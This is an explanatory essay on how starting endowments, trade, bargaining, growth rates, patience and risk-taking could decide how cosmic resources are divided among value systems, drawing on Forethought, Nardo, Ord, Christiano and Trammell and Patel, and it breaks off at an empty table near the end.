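# How starting shares and bargaining power divide long-run resources among value systems

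## What is being divided, and what it means for one value system to dominate

If people, institutions or AI systems one day spread beyond Earth, they will decide what to do with the matter and energy they find there, and they are unlikely to agree. The long-run division of resources is how much of that matter and energy ends up being used according to each view of what is worth doing. One view could end up governing nearly everything, or several could each govern a part.

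A simple case comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future. In it, most people want a familiar kind of good life on Earth and nearby worlds. A minority are total utilitarians, who hold that the best future is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing and would use every galaxy to produce it. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

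Two worse outcomes are also possible. The majority might ban what the minority wants to do, while giving up little itself, and leave the other galaxies empty. Or the minority might grow strong enough to take the Milky Way too. Which of these happens depends on what each group holds at the start and what each can do to the other, so the groups' values alone don't determine it.

### How much there is

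Most of the universe is out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere inside it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies (rounded from 17.5 billion because galaxy counts are uncertain) and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. That is under 5 percent of the galaxies now observable. *A Map of the Universe* gives a compatible estimate that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10^21 stars in all, near the bottom of Ord's range.

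The 20 billion galaxies are an upper limit, and the reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the travel speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) sketched self-copying probes that would travel at 50, 80 or 99 percent of light speed. If the probes could hold those speeds for the whole journey, they would reach roughly 2.5, 10 and 19 billion galaxies by Ord's cube rule. Probes that coast would reach fewer, because they lose speed as space expands.

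Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching the whole project would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. In their design, each probe would carry a device of about 30 grams that builds everything else on arrival. Nobody has built any of this. The estimates rest on known physics and on guesswork about what future engineers could plausibly make. But if they are even roughly right, a party could claim the far galaxies.

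Physics alone gives little reason to hurry. About three galaxies become unreachable with each year of delay, but by Ord's figures it takes some 50 million years to lose 1 percent of those now reachable. A party that fears a rival will see more reason to hurry.

Resources close to Earth in space and time ("near resources") are a tiny part of the whole. Gravity binds our galaxy to 54 others in the Local Group. Everything outside the group is drifting away and will be unreachable from here in about 150 billion years. The group contains 55 galaxies out of 20 billion, or about one in 360 million. The other galaxies, together with the far future, make up the distant resources.

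How much a group can do with its energy may depend on when it uses it. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit falls with the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that by waiting 500 billion years, a civilisation could do a trillion times as much computation with the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible. Still, a group that values simulated minds and is willing to wait has far more to gain from the distant future than a group that wants good lives for people in the next thousand years.

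All these numbers rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy stays constant. If the density changes, the limits could be quite different. Aliens could also reduce the total available to humanity. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) models civilisations that expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy. *Stratified Utopia* (Cleo Nardo, 2025), an essay on how different values might share the cosmos, takes from that model a range of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies for humanity, which is at most 0.15 percent of Ord's total. Nardo worries that this could be too little even for people with modest wants. That seems too gloomy, since 100,000 galaxies is still about 1,800 Local Groups, and almost all of the loss would fall on those who wanted the remaining galaxies.

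### Value systems, and what more resources are worth to them

A value system is a settled view of what is worth bringing about. A person, group, institution or AI can hold one. Nardo uses the idea broadly, to include principles about how to act and views about how one's own values may change, as well as a ranking of outcomes. One person can hold several value systems. Nardo's own list includes partying at the weekend, raising children and maximising total wellbeing, the last of which would rule out the partying. A division among value systems therefore need not match any division among people.

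A value system's starting share is the part of all resources it controls before any trade, fight or agreement. Economists call this an endowment.

How much a value system gains from a larger share depends on whether its values are saturating or linear. A limited quantity of resources satisfies saturating values almost fully. For linear values, twice the resources are always twice as good. For saturating values, the table uses Nardo's illustrative figure that 1 percent of all resources is 99 percent as good as all of them.

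| Share of all resources | Value achieved, saturating values | Value achieved, linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | between 99% and 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

One percent of everything is 200 million galaxies, so most saturating values would presumably be fully satisfied with far less. As a small test, Nardo imagines the universe being ten times larger or ten times smaller. The part of Nardo that enjoys weekend parties is not at all pleased by the larger universe or saddened by the smaller one. Nardo concedes that the test may mislead, because people think about "the universe" abstractly and might react differently to a real decision about real galaxies.

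Forethought accepts that self-interested wants usually saturate faster than altruistic ones, but argues that they can also be linear. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Wants can also change in importance as people grow richer, because they satisfy their faster-saturating wants and put the extra resources toward whichever want saturates most slowly. In the opening case, the majority that is content with the Milky Way today might therefore want the other galaxies too once it is a billion times richer.

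Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same pool of resources can almost fully satisfy both. This can happen when each wants a different place or period, as in the opening case, or when a single use serves both. For example, a hedonist who cares only about bliss and a philosopher who cares mainly about wisdom might settle on a society of very blissful and very wise beings. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Two groups that both prize worship but disagree about the god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Compatibility is least likely between two linear value systems that each want every galaxy for a different, very specific purpose.

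### Five routes to a division

Nardo names five ways the cosmos could be divided and gives a different meaning of dominance for each.

| Route | The part a value system plays | What gives it dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A trader with a starting share | Equity: it owns nearly everything at the outset |
| War | An army | Strategic advantage |
| Bargaining | A negotiator | Bargaining power |
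| An authority that carries out humanity's extrapolated values | One of the considerations the authority weighs | Consideration: the authority counts little else |
| An autocrat | One of the autocrat's own preferences | Preferential weighting: the autocrat cares about little else |

Markets and bargaining both end in a deal, but in a market each party already owns something and exchanges it at a price. Nardo's bargainers instead negotiate over the whole division directly, without transferring property or paying prices, so the outcome depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. The fourth route relies on coherent extrapolated volition, in which a single authority with no rivals works out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, and then does that. A value system with billions of adherents today could fare badly on this route if people would no longer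 hold it after that further learning and thought.

On any of the routes, a value system dominates when it decides how nearly all resources are used, whatever the others want. A count of galaxies alone is therefore misleading. In the opening case, the utilitarians end up with all but one of 20 billion galaxies, but they do not dominate, because they got only what the majority did not want. If the majority had wanted Andromeda as well, it could have held out for it. Nardo is somewhat uneasy about calling a division fair when one side gets 99 percent of the stars. But Nardo replies that theories that measure value by a physical quantity, such as gold or labour, have a poor record compared with theories that start from what people want, and that counting stars would probably do no better. This reply is good as long as the majority's wants stay small.

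The five sources of dominance need not go together. A group could own 2 percent of all wealth and command the only fleet, or a view could have the support of most of humanity but no influence on the autocrat. Nardo holds that no route leads to a shared outcome if one value system dominates, but does not say how large a lead counts as dominance. There is no reason to expect that threshold to be the same in a market as in a war. Nardo also expects the real process to mix several routes. The list leaves out a slower route that Forethought discusses, in which some holdings grow faster than others until they make up most of the total.

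One reader commented under Nardo's essay that the routes are too vague to show how any of them would produce the future it describes. The complaint is partly fair, because the essay is almost entirely in words. Its only algebra is in a footnote about bargaining, but that algebra is useful well beyond bargaining.

### The worked example: N and D

Take two hypothetical value systems. N cares 100 times more about near resources than about distant ones, and D cares 100 times more about distant ones. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to D, and y the fraction of distant resources that goes to D. N gets whatever is left. Their scores, adapted from Nardo's footnote, are:

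U_N = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_D = x + 100y

If N and D split both kinds of resources evenly, x and y are both one half. N then scores 50 for its half of the near resources and 0.5 for its half of the distant ones, for a total of 50.5. D also scores 50.5, with 50 from the distant resources and 0.5 from the near ones. If N instead takes all the near resources and D takes all the distant ones, each scores 100.

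| Outcome | x | y | N's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| N takes all near, D all distant | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| N takes all distant, D all near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D takes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| N takes everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

The fourth row shows dominance by D. Compared with full specialisation, N loses all of its 100 points and D gains one. Because that is still a gain, D will prefer dominance if nothing prevents it.

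Two features of the example affect what one can conclude from it. First, the scores are on separate scales. An even split gives both sides 50.5, but that does not make them equally well off, and the scores cannot be meaningfully added until somebody decides how a point for N compares with a point for D. Second, neither side cares what the other does with its share. If D used its galaxies for something N found horrifying, N's score would not change, whereas most people would care.

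N is also not a saturating value system in the sense defined above, because its value from near resources is proportional to its share of them. Half of the near resources give it half of their value. N is easy to satisfy only because nearly all of its possible value comes from near resources, which are a tiny part of the universe. With all of them and nothing else, it has 100 of its possible 101 points.

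The factor of 100 is low for D. If "near" means the Local Group, a value system that counted every galaxy equally would value the distant resources about 360 million times as much as the near ones. Such a value system would gain even less than D, as a proportion of its total, by pushing N out.

### Two meanings of "stratified"

Nardo uses the term "stratified utopia" for an outcome in which each side gets the region it cares about most, and puts its probability at about 5 percent. In this outcome, the cosmos consists of shells around Earth. The innermost shell contains ordinary human life without its atrocities. Shells further out contain much longer lives, then simulated worlds, and the outermost contain matter arranged to suit values that few people today would recognise. This is regional stratification, in which different value systems get different regions of space, of time, or of simulated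 worlds.

Sociologists also use "stratification" to mean lasting ranks of wealth or power among people. This social stratification can exist without regional stratification, since a single value system could dominate every galaxy and keep the inhabitants in castes. Regions can also differ without social ranks if people in each of them live about equally well and are free to move.

The two are closest in an appendix to Nardo's essay. Nardo wants barriers to information between the shells, so that people in the inner ones can go on caring about ordinary things without knowing about the richer region further out. By most standards of welfare, those people have worse lives than people in the outer shells, and Nardo admits that this seems unjust to them. Nardo proposes to remedy this by moving them outward when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection.

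## Trade from unequal starting shares

Suppose each value system starts with secure ownership of part of the resources and may sell any of it. A small starting share then does little harm to a value system that wants things no others want, but does lasting harm to one that competes with others for the same galaxies.

### What N and D would buy

Let D own a share s of the near resources and the same share s of the distant ones, and let N own the rest. Let p be the price of all the distant resources when all the near ones cost 1. N gets 100 points from the near resources and 1 from the distant ones, so it spends everything on near resources as long as p is above 1/100. D spends everything on distant resources as long as p is below 100. Between those limits each buys only what it favours. The price settles where N's holdings, which are worth (1 − s)(1 + p), pay for exactly all the near resources:

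(1 − s)(1 + p) = 1, so p = s / (1 − s)

At that price, D's holdings are worth exactly as much as all the distant resources. If D starts with 90 percent of everything, p is 9. N trades its tenth of the distant resources for D's nine tenths of the near ones, and both end with 100 points.

| D's starting share | Price p | N's score before and after trade | D's score before and after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
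| 50% | 1 | 50.5 → 100 | 50.5 → 100 |
| 90% | 9 | 10.1 → 100 | 90.9 → 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.01 → 100 | 99.99 → 100 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.1 → 10.1 | 100.9 → 100.9 |

N does well with a starting share of only a tenth because D offers nine tenths of the near resources for trade, has little use for them, and can get at most a tenth of the distant ones in return. N therefore receives a large amount of near resources for each unit of distant resources it gives up.

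The formula works for any s from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. When s is above that range, the price stays at 100, because D would rather keep near resources than pay more for distant ones, and N can no longer buy everything it wants. At that point, owning nearly everything at the outset, which Nardo calls equity, begins to give D dominance.

The threshold falls as the richer side places less value on what the poorer side wants. If D valued the distant resources k times as much as the near ones, N would need a starting share of 1/(k + 1). If D counts every galaxy equally, k is about 360 million, so N could trade for the whole Local Group with a starting share of about one part in 360 million.

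All this assumes that many separate holders compete on each side. A single owner of D's 90 percent could set the price. N's tenth of the distant resources is worth only 0.1 points to N, so N would accept anything above 0.1 percent of the near resources for it. N would then stay at about 10 points, and D would finish with almost 101. At the competitive price, the richer side gains little. If D held 99 percent of everything, it would gain a hundredth of a point from trade, so it would have almost no reason of its own to keep the market open.

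### Rivals for the same resource

If N instead has the same tastes as D, both want distant resources 100 times as much as near ones, but for different purposes. There is no price at which one wants to sell what the other wants to buy, so they don't trade. A 90/10 starting split stays 90/10, with scores of 90.9 and 10.1.

Most real cases would mix the two patterns. Suppose N and D keep their original tastes and a third party, E, wants only distant resources but would use them differently from D. Each of the three starts with a third of both kinds. A share of the distant resources now trades for twice as large a share of the near ones. N trades its third of the distant resources for the two thirds of the near resources that it lacks, and D and E each end up with half of the distant resources. N has 100 points and D has 50.

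If D had started with 60 percent, E with 30 and N with 10, N would still get all the near resources, so trade makes its starting share almost irrelevant. Trade doesn't change the 2:1 ratio between the two rivals, so D would get two thirds of the distant resources and E one third.

### Trade between moral views

The same equations apply whether N and D want things for themselves or because they think them right. Economists count moral preferences among a person's preferences but have seldom studied exchange based on them. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, named such exchange and gave it its first extended treatment. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of hers to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a larger improvement in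 the world. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already suggested that rival value systems could expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

Trade can work even between direct opponents. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Both would rather see the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they can agree to send it there. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would give the other $9,000 to the gun control charity. The donor with the larger budget keeps an advantage on the disputed issue, just as the side with the larger starting share does between D and E.

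Each side will accept no less than what it would have without a deal. If property is secure, that minimum is the value of its starting share. In Ord's examples of trade between individuals, it is much harder to establish what would happen without a deal. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts, but he cannot easily know whether she would have given the money anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust and thinks contract law cannot solve it. He also warns that people might take up a bad habit in the hope that somebody will pay them to stop.

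There is little practical experience with moral trade. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later upheld the practice. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to match Republican donations with equal Democratic ones and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, though he thinks they could still be large. These gains are also measured only by the traders' own values. If N sells its far galaxies to D, and a third party finds D's plans for them horrifying, the sale makes the future worse by that party's values.

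### What would still be worth trading

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill applied the idea to the long-run future in *Convergence and Compromise*, their essay for Forethought. Investors often trade today because they disagree about what will happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this motive to weaken, since superintelligent advisers might remove much of the disagreement. But people would still want different things. One group might want rocky planets that could support life, while another might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some will care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or more about people alive now than about people in a billion years.

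Attitudes to risk would also still differ, because some risks will remain however much anyone knows. For example, a civilisation may be unable to tell in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group with saturating values has good reason to prefer a guaranteed planet nearby to a gamble on a thousand galaxies, while a group with linear values may prefer the gamble. This is another reason to expect something like the trade between N and D.

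Moorhouse and MacAskill also think several obstacles to trade would shrink. Superintelligent AI might make contracts impossible to break, and large numbers of AI delegates could search for deals at very little cost. This would help each side check whether the other keeps its promises, but it would help less with counterfactual trust, since even a perfectly enforced contract does not show what a party would have done without it.

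Trade also requires that buyers be allowed to use what they buy. A majority could sell the far galaxies to a minority and then outlaw what the minority wants to do there. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

### Hybrid goods and similar views

Two linear value systems that want the same galaxies may still gain by producing something they both value, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose each controls one galaxy, and a mixed society would be 80 percent as good, by each side's standards, as the society it would build alone. If both galaxies go to the mixed society, each side gets 1.6 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1.

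With two equal partners, the gain is at most twofold. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal for 100 different value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases. Unequal shares limit the gain further. If an owner of nine galaxies and an owner of one turned all ten into the mixed society, the larger owner would lose, getting 8 galaxies' worth of value instead of 9. It could match the smaller owner's galaxy with one of its own and keep the other eight for itself. Both would gain a little, but the larger owner's advantage would remain.

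Some rivals cannot gain even this much. A hybrid does not help the two groups of worshippers who disagree about the god if both see no value in worshipping two gods at once.

The long-run share of an altruistic view with linear values therefore depends mainly on how many others compete for distant resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 1 percent of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If everyone started with equal holdings and only people with linear preferences wanted the far galaxies, altruists would end up with about 1 percent of those galaxies, ten times their share of the population.

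The factor of ten comes from the observation that few people today care about anything on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually altruistic. Forethought offers no data for it, and it could easily be much lower. Many more people might adopt linear values after long reflection with the help of superintelligent AI, or after becoming rich enough to satisfy all their other wants. If everyone did, the factor would fall to one. Even the altruists may disagree about the best use of a galaxy, and would then compete with each other too.

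### Why the date matters

The timing of a deal matters because wealth changes what people will trade. Someone who would give up the galaxies today for a comfortable life has little reason to accept the same deal once they are rich enough to have every comfort.

The worked example shows how much the timing of trade could matter. N starts with 90 percent of both near and distant resources, and D starts with 10 percent. If they trade while N still cares mainly about near resources, D gets all the distant ones and scores 100 points. If they wait until N wants distant resources as much as D does, they trade nothing, D stays at 10.1 points, and N uses 90 percent of the distant resources for its own purposes.

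An early deal would therefore favour D, but N might later regret it bitterly. To survive the change, a contract would have to bind people who want very different things from what its signers wanted.

There is only weak evidence at present that the very rich would turn to altruism instead. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. If they are any guide, many of the new linear wants will be for things like private art collections the size of a solar system. But today's billionaires are still far poorer than the owner of a galaxy, so their giving is little evidence of what such an owner would do.

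### Goods that everyone wants a little

Linear value systems could gain far more from one another if they also shared a weaker preference. Suppose that 1,000 holders each control one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on its own project at 1, a unit spent on a shared good at 0.1, and a unit spent on another holder's project at 0. Acting alone, each funds its own project and gets a value of 1. If all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a value of 100, from 1,000 units worth 0.1 each.

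This shared good is a moral public good, meaning that people want it to exist for moral reasons and get what they want whoever pays for it. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he was equally glad to see it relieved whether he or somebody else had paid.

*Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) gave the idea its present name and illustrated it with a kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Money is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A noble therefore gets only a hundredth as much satisfaction from giving a peasant a dollar as from keeping it. If all the nobles are taxed, the peasants receive $1,000 for each dollar that any one noble pays, and that noble values the result ten times as much as the dollar, so every noble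 can sensibly refuse to give and still vote for the tax.

Starting shares matter here in a way that they did not between N and D, where N could get nearly everything it wanted when D owned 99 percent. Suppose one holder has 900 of the 1,000 units and 100 others have one each. If all the units went to the shared good, the large holder would give up 900 and get a benefit worth 100. It would contribute at most about 11, even if that were the only way to get the small holders to contribute all of theirs. In this example, anyone who starts with more than a tenth of the total does better by keeping it than by joining a full agreement.

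Forethought works through a larger case with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person wants some basic comforts, with rapidly diminishing returns. Beyond those, a person values a dollar spent on simulated copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
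| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who act together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, twice what it takes to outweigh the preference for copies. With fewer than 5 billion owners, that preference would outweigh the shared good. Forethought concludes that power should be widely spread and that people need some means of acting together. It thinks people might plausibly prefer their own projects by a factor of only a few thousand or a few million, in which case far fewer owners would be enough.

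### Free-riding and other objections

The main difficulty is getting holders to act together, because each does better by staying out if the rest contribute. In the case of the 1,000 equal holders, one who stays out while the other 999 contribute gets 99.9 from the shared good and 1 from its own project, for a total of 100.9, compared with 100 if it contributes.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would block it. Forethought modelled a contract that requires only 900 of 1,000 people to sign, after which each signatory pays $1. Each person values the shared good at 1 percent of their own projects and decides without knowing what the others will do. The contract has only about a 33 percent chance of going ahead, although each signatory would get $9 of value for $1. Among 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001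 percent of their own projects, the chance falls to 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would get $900 of value.

Better technology might make matters worse by letting someone who expects such a contract alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, and others would use their own resources to produce the good that this person used to want. This is another form of the counterfactual problem, and inspecting people's present values cannot solve it. An organiser could promise to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but would have to make the promise before anyone altered their mind.

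For these reasons Forethought favours a government that can tax people to fund shared goods, although this also taxes people who don't want those goods. The model leaves out repeated rounds in which people can see who has paid, so it doesn't show that voluntary agreement must fail.

Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, which could lead agents to fund shared goods without a government. An agent reasoning this way treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of very many similar agents elsewhere, including agents it can never affect. It expects them to fund shared goods if it does, and to free-ride if it free-rides. Even a single ruler would then have a reason to fund shared goods. This works only for agents who accept that way of making decisions and believe their choices are sufficiently correlated with the others' choices. Forethought's writers disagree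 about how large the effect would be.

A more basic objection is that many people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, whatever it achieves. They rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. If that continues, an agreement that makes the shared good billions of times cheaper will not increase spending on it. Forethought accepts this objection, which is serious because it is based on how people behave now, while the optimistic case depends on an assumed formula.

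In a comment on *Moral public goods*, one reader objected that Christiano's nobles are just charitable enough to vote for the tax but not quite enough to give without it. Real people vary in how charitable they are, and some would give without any agreement. Another reader asked why countries have done so little to coordinate foreign aid if everyone wants poverty to end, but later acknowledged the World Bank and the international aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

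Spreading power widely can reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for private purposes and would spend anything beyond that on the shared good. A ruler with 1,000 units would keep one and give 999. If 1,000 people had one unit each and valued a unit spent on the shared good at less than a thousandth of a unit spent privately, they would give nothing, even with a perfect agreement to contribute together.

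People also may not agree on the good with the widest appeal. In one of Forethought's examples, nationalists value a benefit to their country 100 times as much as a good that all humanity shares. A billion of them would do better pooling their resources for their country than joining an agreement among all 10 billion people. Other coalitions might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space empty as nature reserves.

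## How shares grow: saving, returns and patience

Trade works with whatever each side holds on the day of the deal. Until that day holdings grow, and they rarely grow at the same speed. Suppose D owns 1 percent of all wealth, N owns the other 99 percent, and D's yearly growth rate is higher by d. The ratio of D's wealth to N's starts at 1/99, and after t years it is e^(dt) times as large. D draws level when e^(dt) reaches 99:

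t = ln(99) / d ≈ 4.6 / d

| D's share of all wealth | Years needed if D grows 1 percentage point faster | Years needed if D grows 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 230 | 23 |
| 50% | 460 | 46 |
| 91% | 690 | 69 |
| 99% | 920 | 92 |

Rising from half to 99 percent takes as long as rising from 1 percent to half. With a one-point advantage, D would still look like a small minority after two centuries.

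Fast growth cannot last very long in a finite universe. If humanity's energy use grew by 10 percent a year, it would exceed the combined output of all reachable stars in less than 900 years. But 46 years is well within that limit, and shares can keep shifting after total growth has stopped, for example when a holder who wants to spend now sells its galaxies to one who is willing to wait.

If N and D traded early at the competitive price, it would not matter much which of them grew faster, because even a holder of 1 percent could buy everything it favours. If they put off trading, N is the one at risk. Suppose they start with equal shares and N grows one percentage point a year more slowly. After 460 years, N would fall below the 1/101 of the total that it needs. If D counts every galaxy equally, N would have nearly 2,000 years before its share became too small. Rivals such as D and E, who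 want the same galaxies, have no such protection, so the share of whichever grows more slowly shrinks.

### Machines that need workers

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists disagreed. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI.

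Their argument depends on whether capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labour) complements workers or substitutes for them. If it complements them, a third hammer adds little when there are only two workers to use it. When capital is plentiful and workers are scarce, the return on capital then falls and wages rise. If doubling the capital stock cuts the return by more than half, the owners' combined income falls.

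Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the owners as a group end up poorer, while everyone who drinks the water gains. In the same way, a rich family that saved more held down the incomes of other rich families.

Good evidence supports this view of the past. Capital's share of national income in developed countries stayed between about 20 and 40 percent for a very long time. Countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

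Full automation would remove the correction. Robots that can build, run and repair other robots stay useful as they multiply, because a shortage of workers no longer limits them. The return on capital then falls slowly or not at all, and the share of income that goes to owners rises towards 100 percent. Capital can also grow without new labour-saving inventions.

Young people today build up wealth by saving out of wages, and poor countries grow quickly by giving underused workers better equipment. If labour earns almost nothing, neither group can catch up this way, and incomes stay roughly proportional to the capital each started with.

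### Who owns the capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

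If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise income inequality to about the level of wealth inequality, 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips, robots or energy. Companies hold the capital that would gain most, so Trammell and Patel think income inequality could reach something like 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

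Inequality would stop at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the last two conditions to fail. Historically the rich have saved more. They can also buy investments that small savers cannot, including young private companies in their years of fastest growth. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today.

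Trammell has since become less worried about access. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he pointed out that privately held companies make up well under a fifth of the value of sizeable American companies. He guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier. If he is right, the long-run division depends more on differences in saving and less on differences in access.

### Patience and slow satiation

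The idea that the most patient end up with everything is much older than Piketty's book. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey suggested that if people differ in patience, society will eventually split into two classes, a thrifty one that owns all the capital and another that lives at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for an economy where nobody can borrow against future wages.

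Suppose one family saves only if capital returns more than 3 percent a year, and another only if it returns more than 4 percent. If the return starts at 6 percent, both save, which adds to the capital stock and lowers the return. Once it drops below 4 percent, the second family starts spending its savings, while the first keeps saving until the return reaches 3 percent. At that point the first family owns all the capital and the second lives on its wages. In a fully automated economy, the second family might have no wages.

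If the return never falls, the less patient family can get richer forever and still end up with almost none of the total. The standard formula for how fast a saver's spending grows (and wealth with it, when all income comes from capital) is

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the yearly return, ρ is impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of spending is worth as much as the last. A higher θ means the saver's wants saturate faster, and when θ is near zero, value is almost linear in spending.

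With a return of 10 percent and θ equal to 1, savers whose impatience is 3 and 4 percent see their wealth grow at 7 and 6 percent a year. Both become very rich, but the 4 percent saver's share of wealth still shrinks towards zero. The smaller share hardly matters for buying goods that robots can make in any quantity, but it matters a great deal for buying galaxies, because their number is fixed and buyers bid against each other.

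Wants that saturate slowly can have the same effect as patience. Suppose two holders both have an impatience of 2 percent, and the return is again 10 percent. A holder with θ equal to 1 grows at 8 percent a year, and one with θ equal to 2 grows at 4 percent. If the first starts with 1 percent of the total, it would catch up with the second in about 115 years. Trammell argued in Patel's interview that a person who never has enough capital will rationally save more than one who does, and will own most of the wealth in the long run.

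So linear values are an advantage while growth lasts, even for someone no more patient than the rest. In Becker's economy the advantage disappears because growth ends when the return equals the impatience of the most patient family, and how fast wants saturate then no longer matters.

### The Kelly rule

Returns are also risky, and a holder can lose everything by taking too much risk. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

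For an even-money bet, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction of one's wealth equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60 percent and loses it with a probability of 40 percent, the rule is to stake 20 percent. In a typical run of five such bets, three win and two lose. Someone who follows the rule multiplies their wealth by 1.2 three times and by 0.8 twice, and finishes 10.6 percent ahead. Someone who stakes 40 percent each time multiplies their wealth by 1.4 three times and by 0.6 twice, and finishes about 1 percent behind.

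| Part of wealth staked on each bet | Growth per bet, average over all outcomes | Growth per bet, typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | everything lost |

The average in the last row is high because a few gamblers win enormous amounts. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten bets and ending with 1,024 times the original wealth.

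A holder with linear values should want the highest average result, and so should stake everything on every favorable bet. In almost every possible future, that holder ends up with nothing. Linear values therefore encourage saving, which increases a share, but also gambles that destroy it. Splitting the money among many independent bets brings the typical result much closer to the average, but doesn't help against dangers that would strike all the holdings at once, such as a war.

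In a 1992 paper, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that, among investors who save the same fraction of their wealth, the one whose rule comes closest to Kelly's ends up with everything. Trammell and Patel use a version of this result. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly as Kelly's rule prescribes, the probability that those people own at least 99 percent of the world tends to 1 over time. The same is true of any other share below 100 percent.

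In 2006 Blume and Easley reached a different result for investors who choose how much to save. They assumed that people can insure against every risk and that the total available to consume stays within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, survival depends on patience and the accuracy of people's forecasts, not on their taste for risk. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, as Trammell and Patel more or less expect, forecasts will differ little and patience will determine who survives.

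| Assumptions | What decides who ends up with nearly everything |
|---|---|
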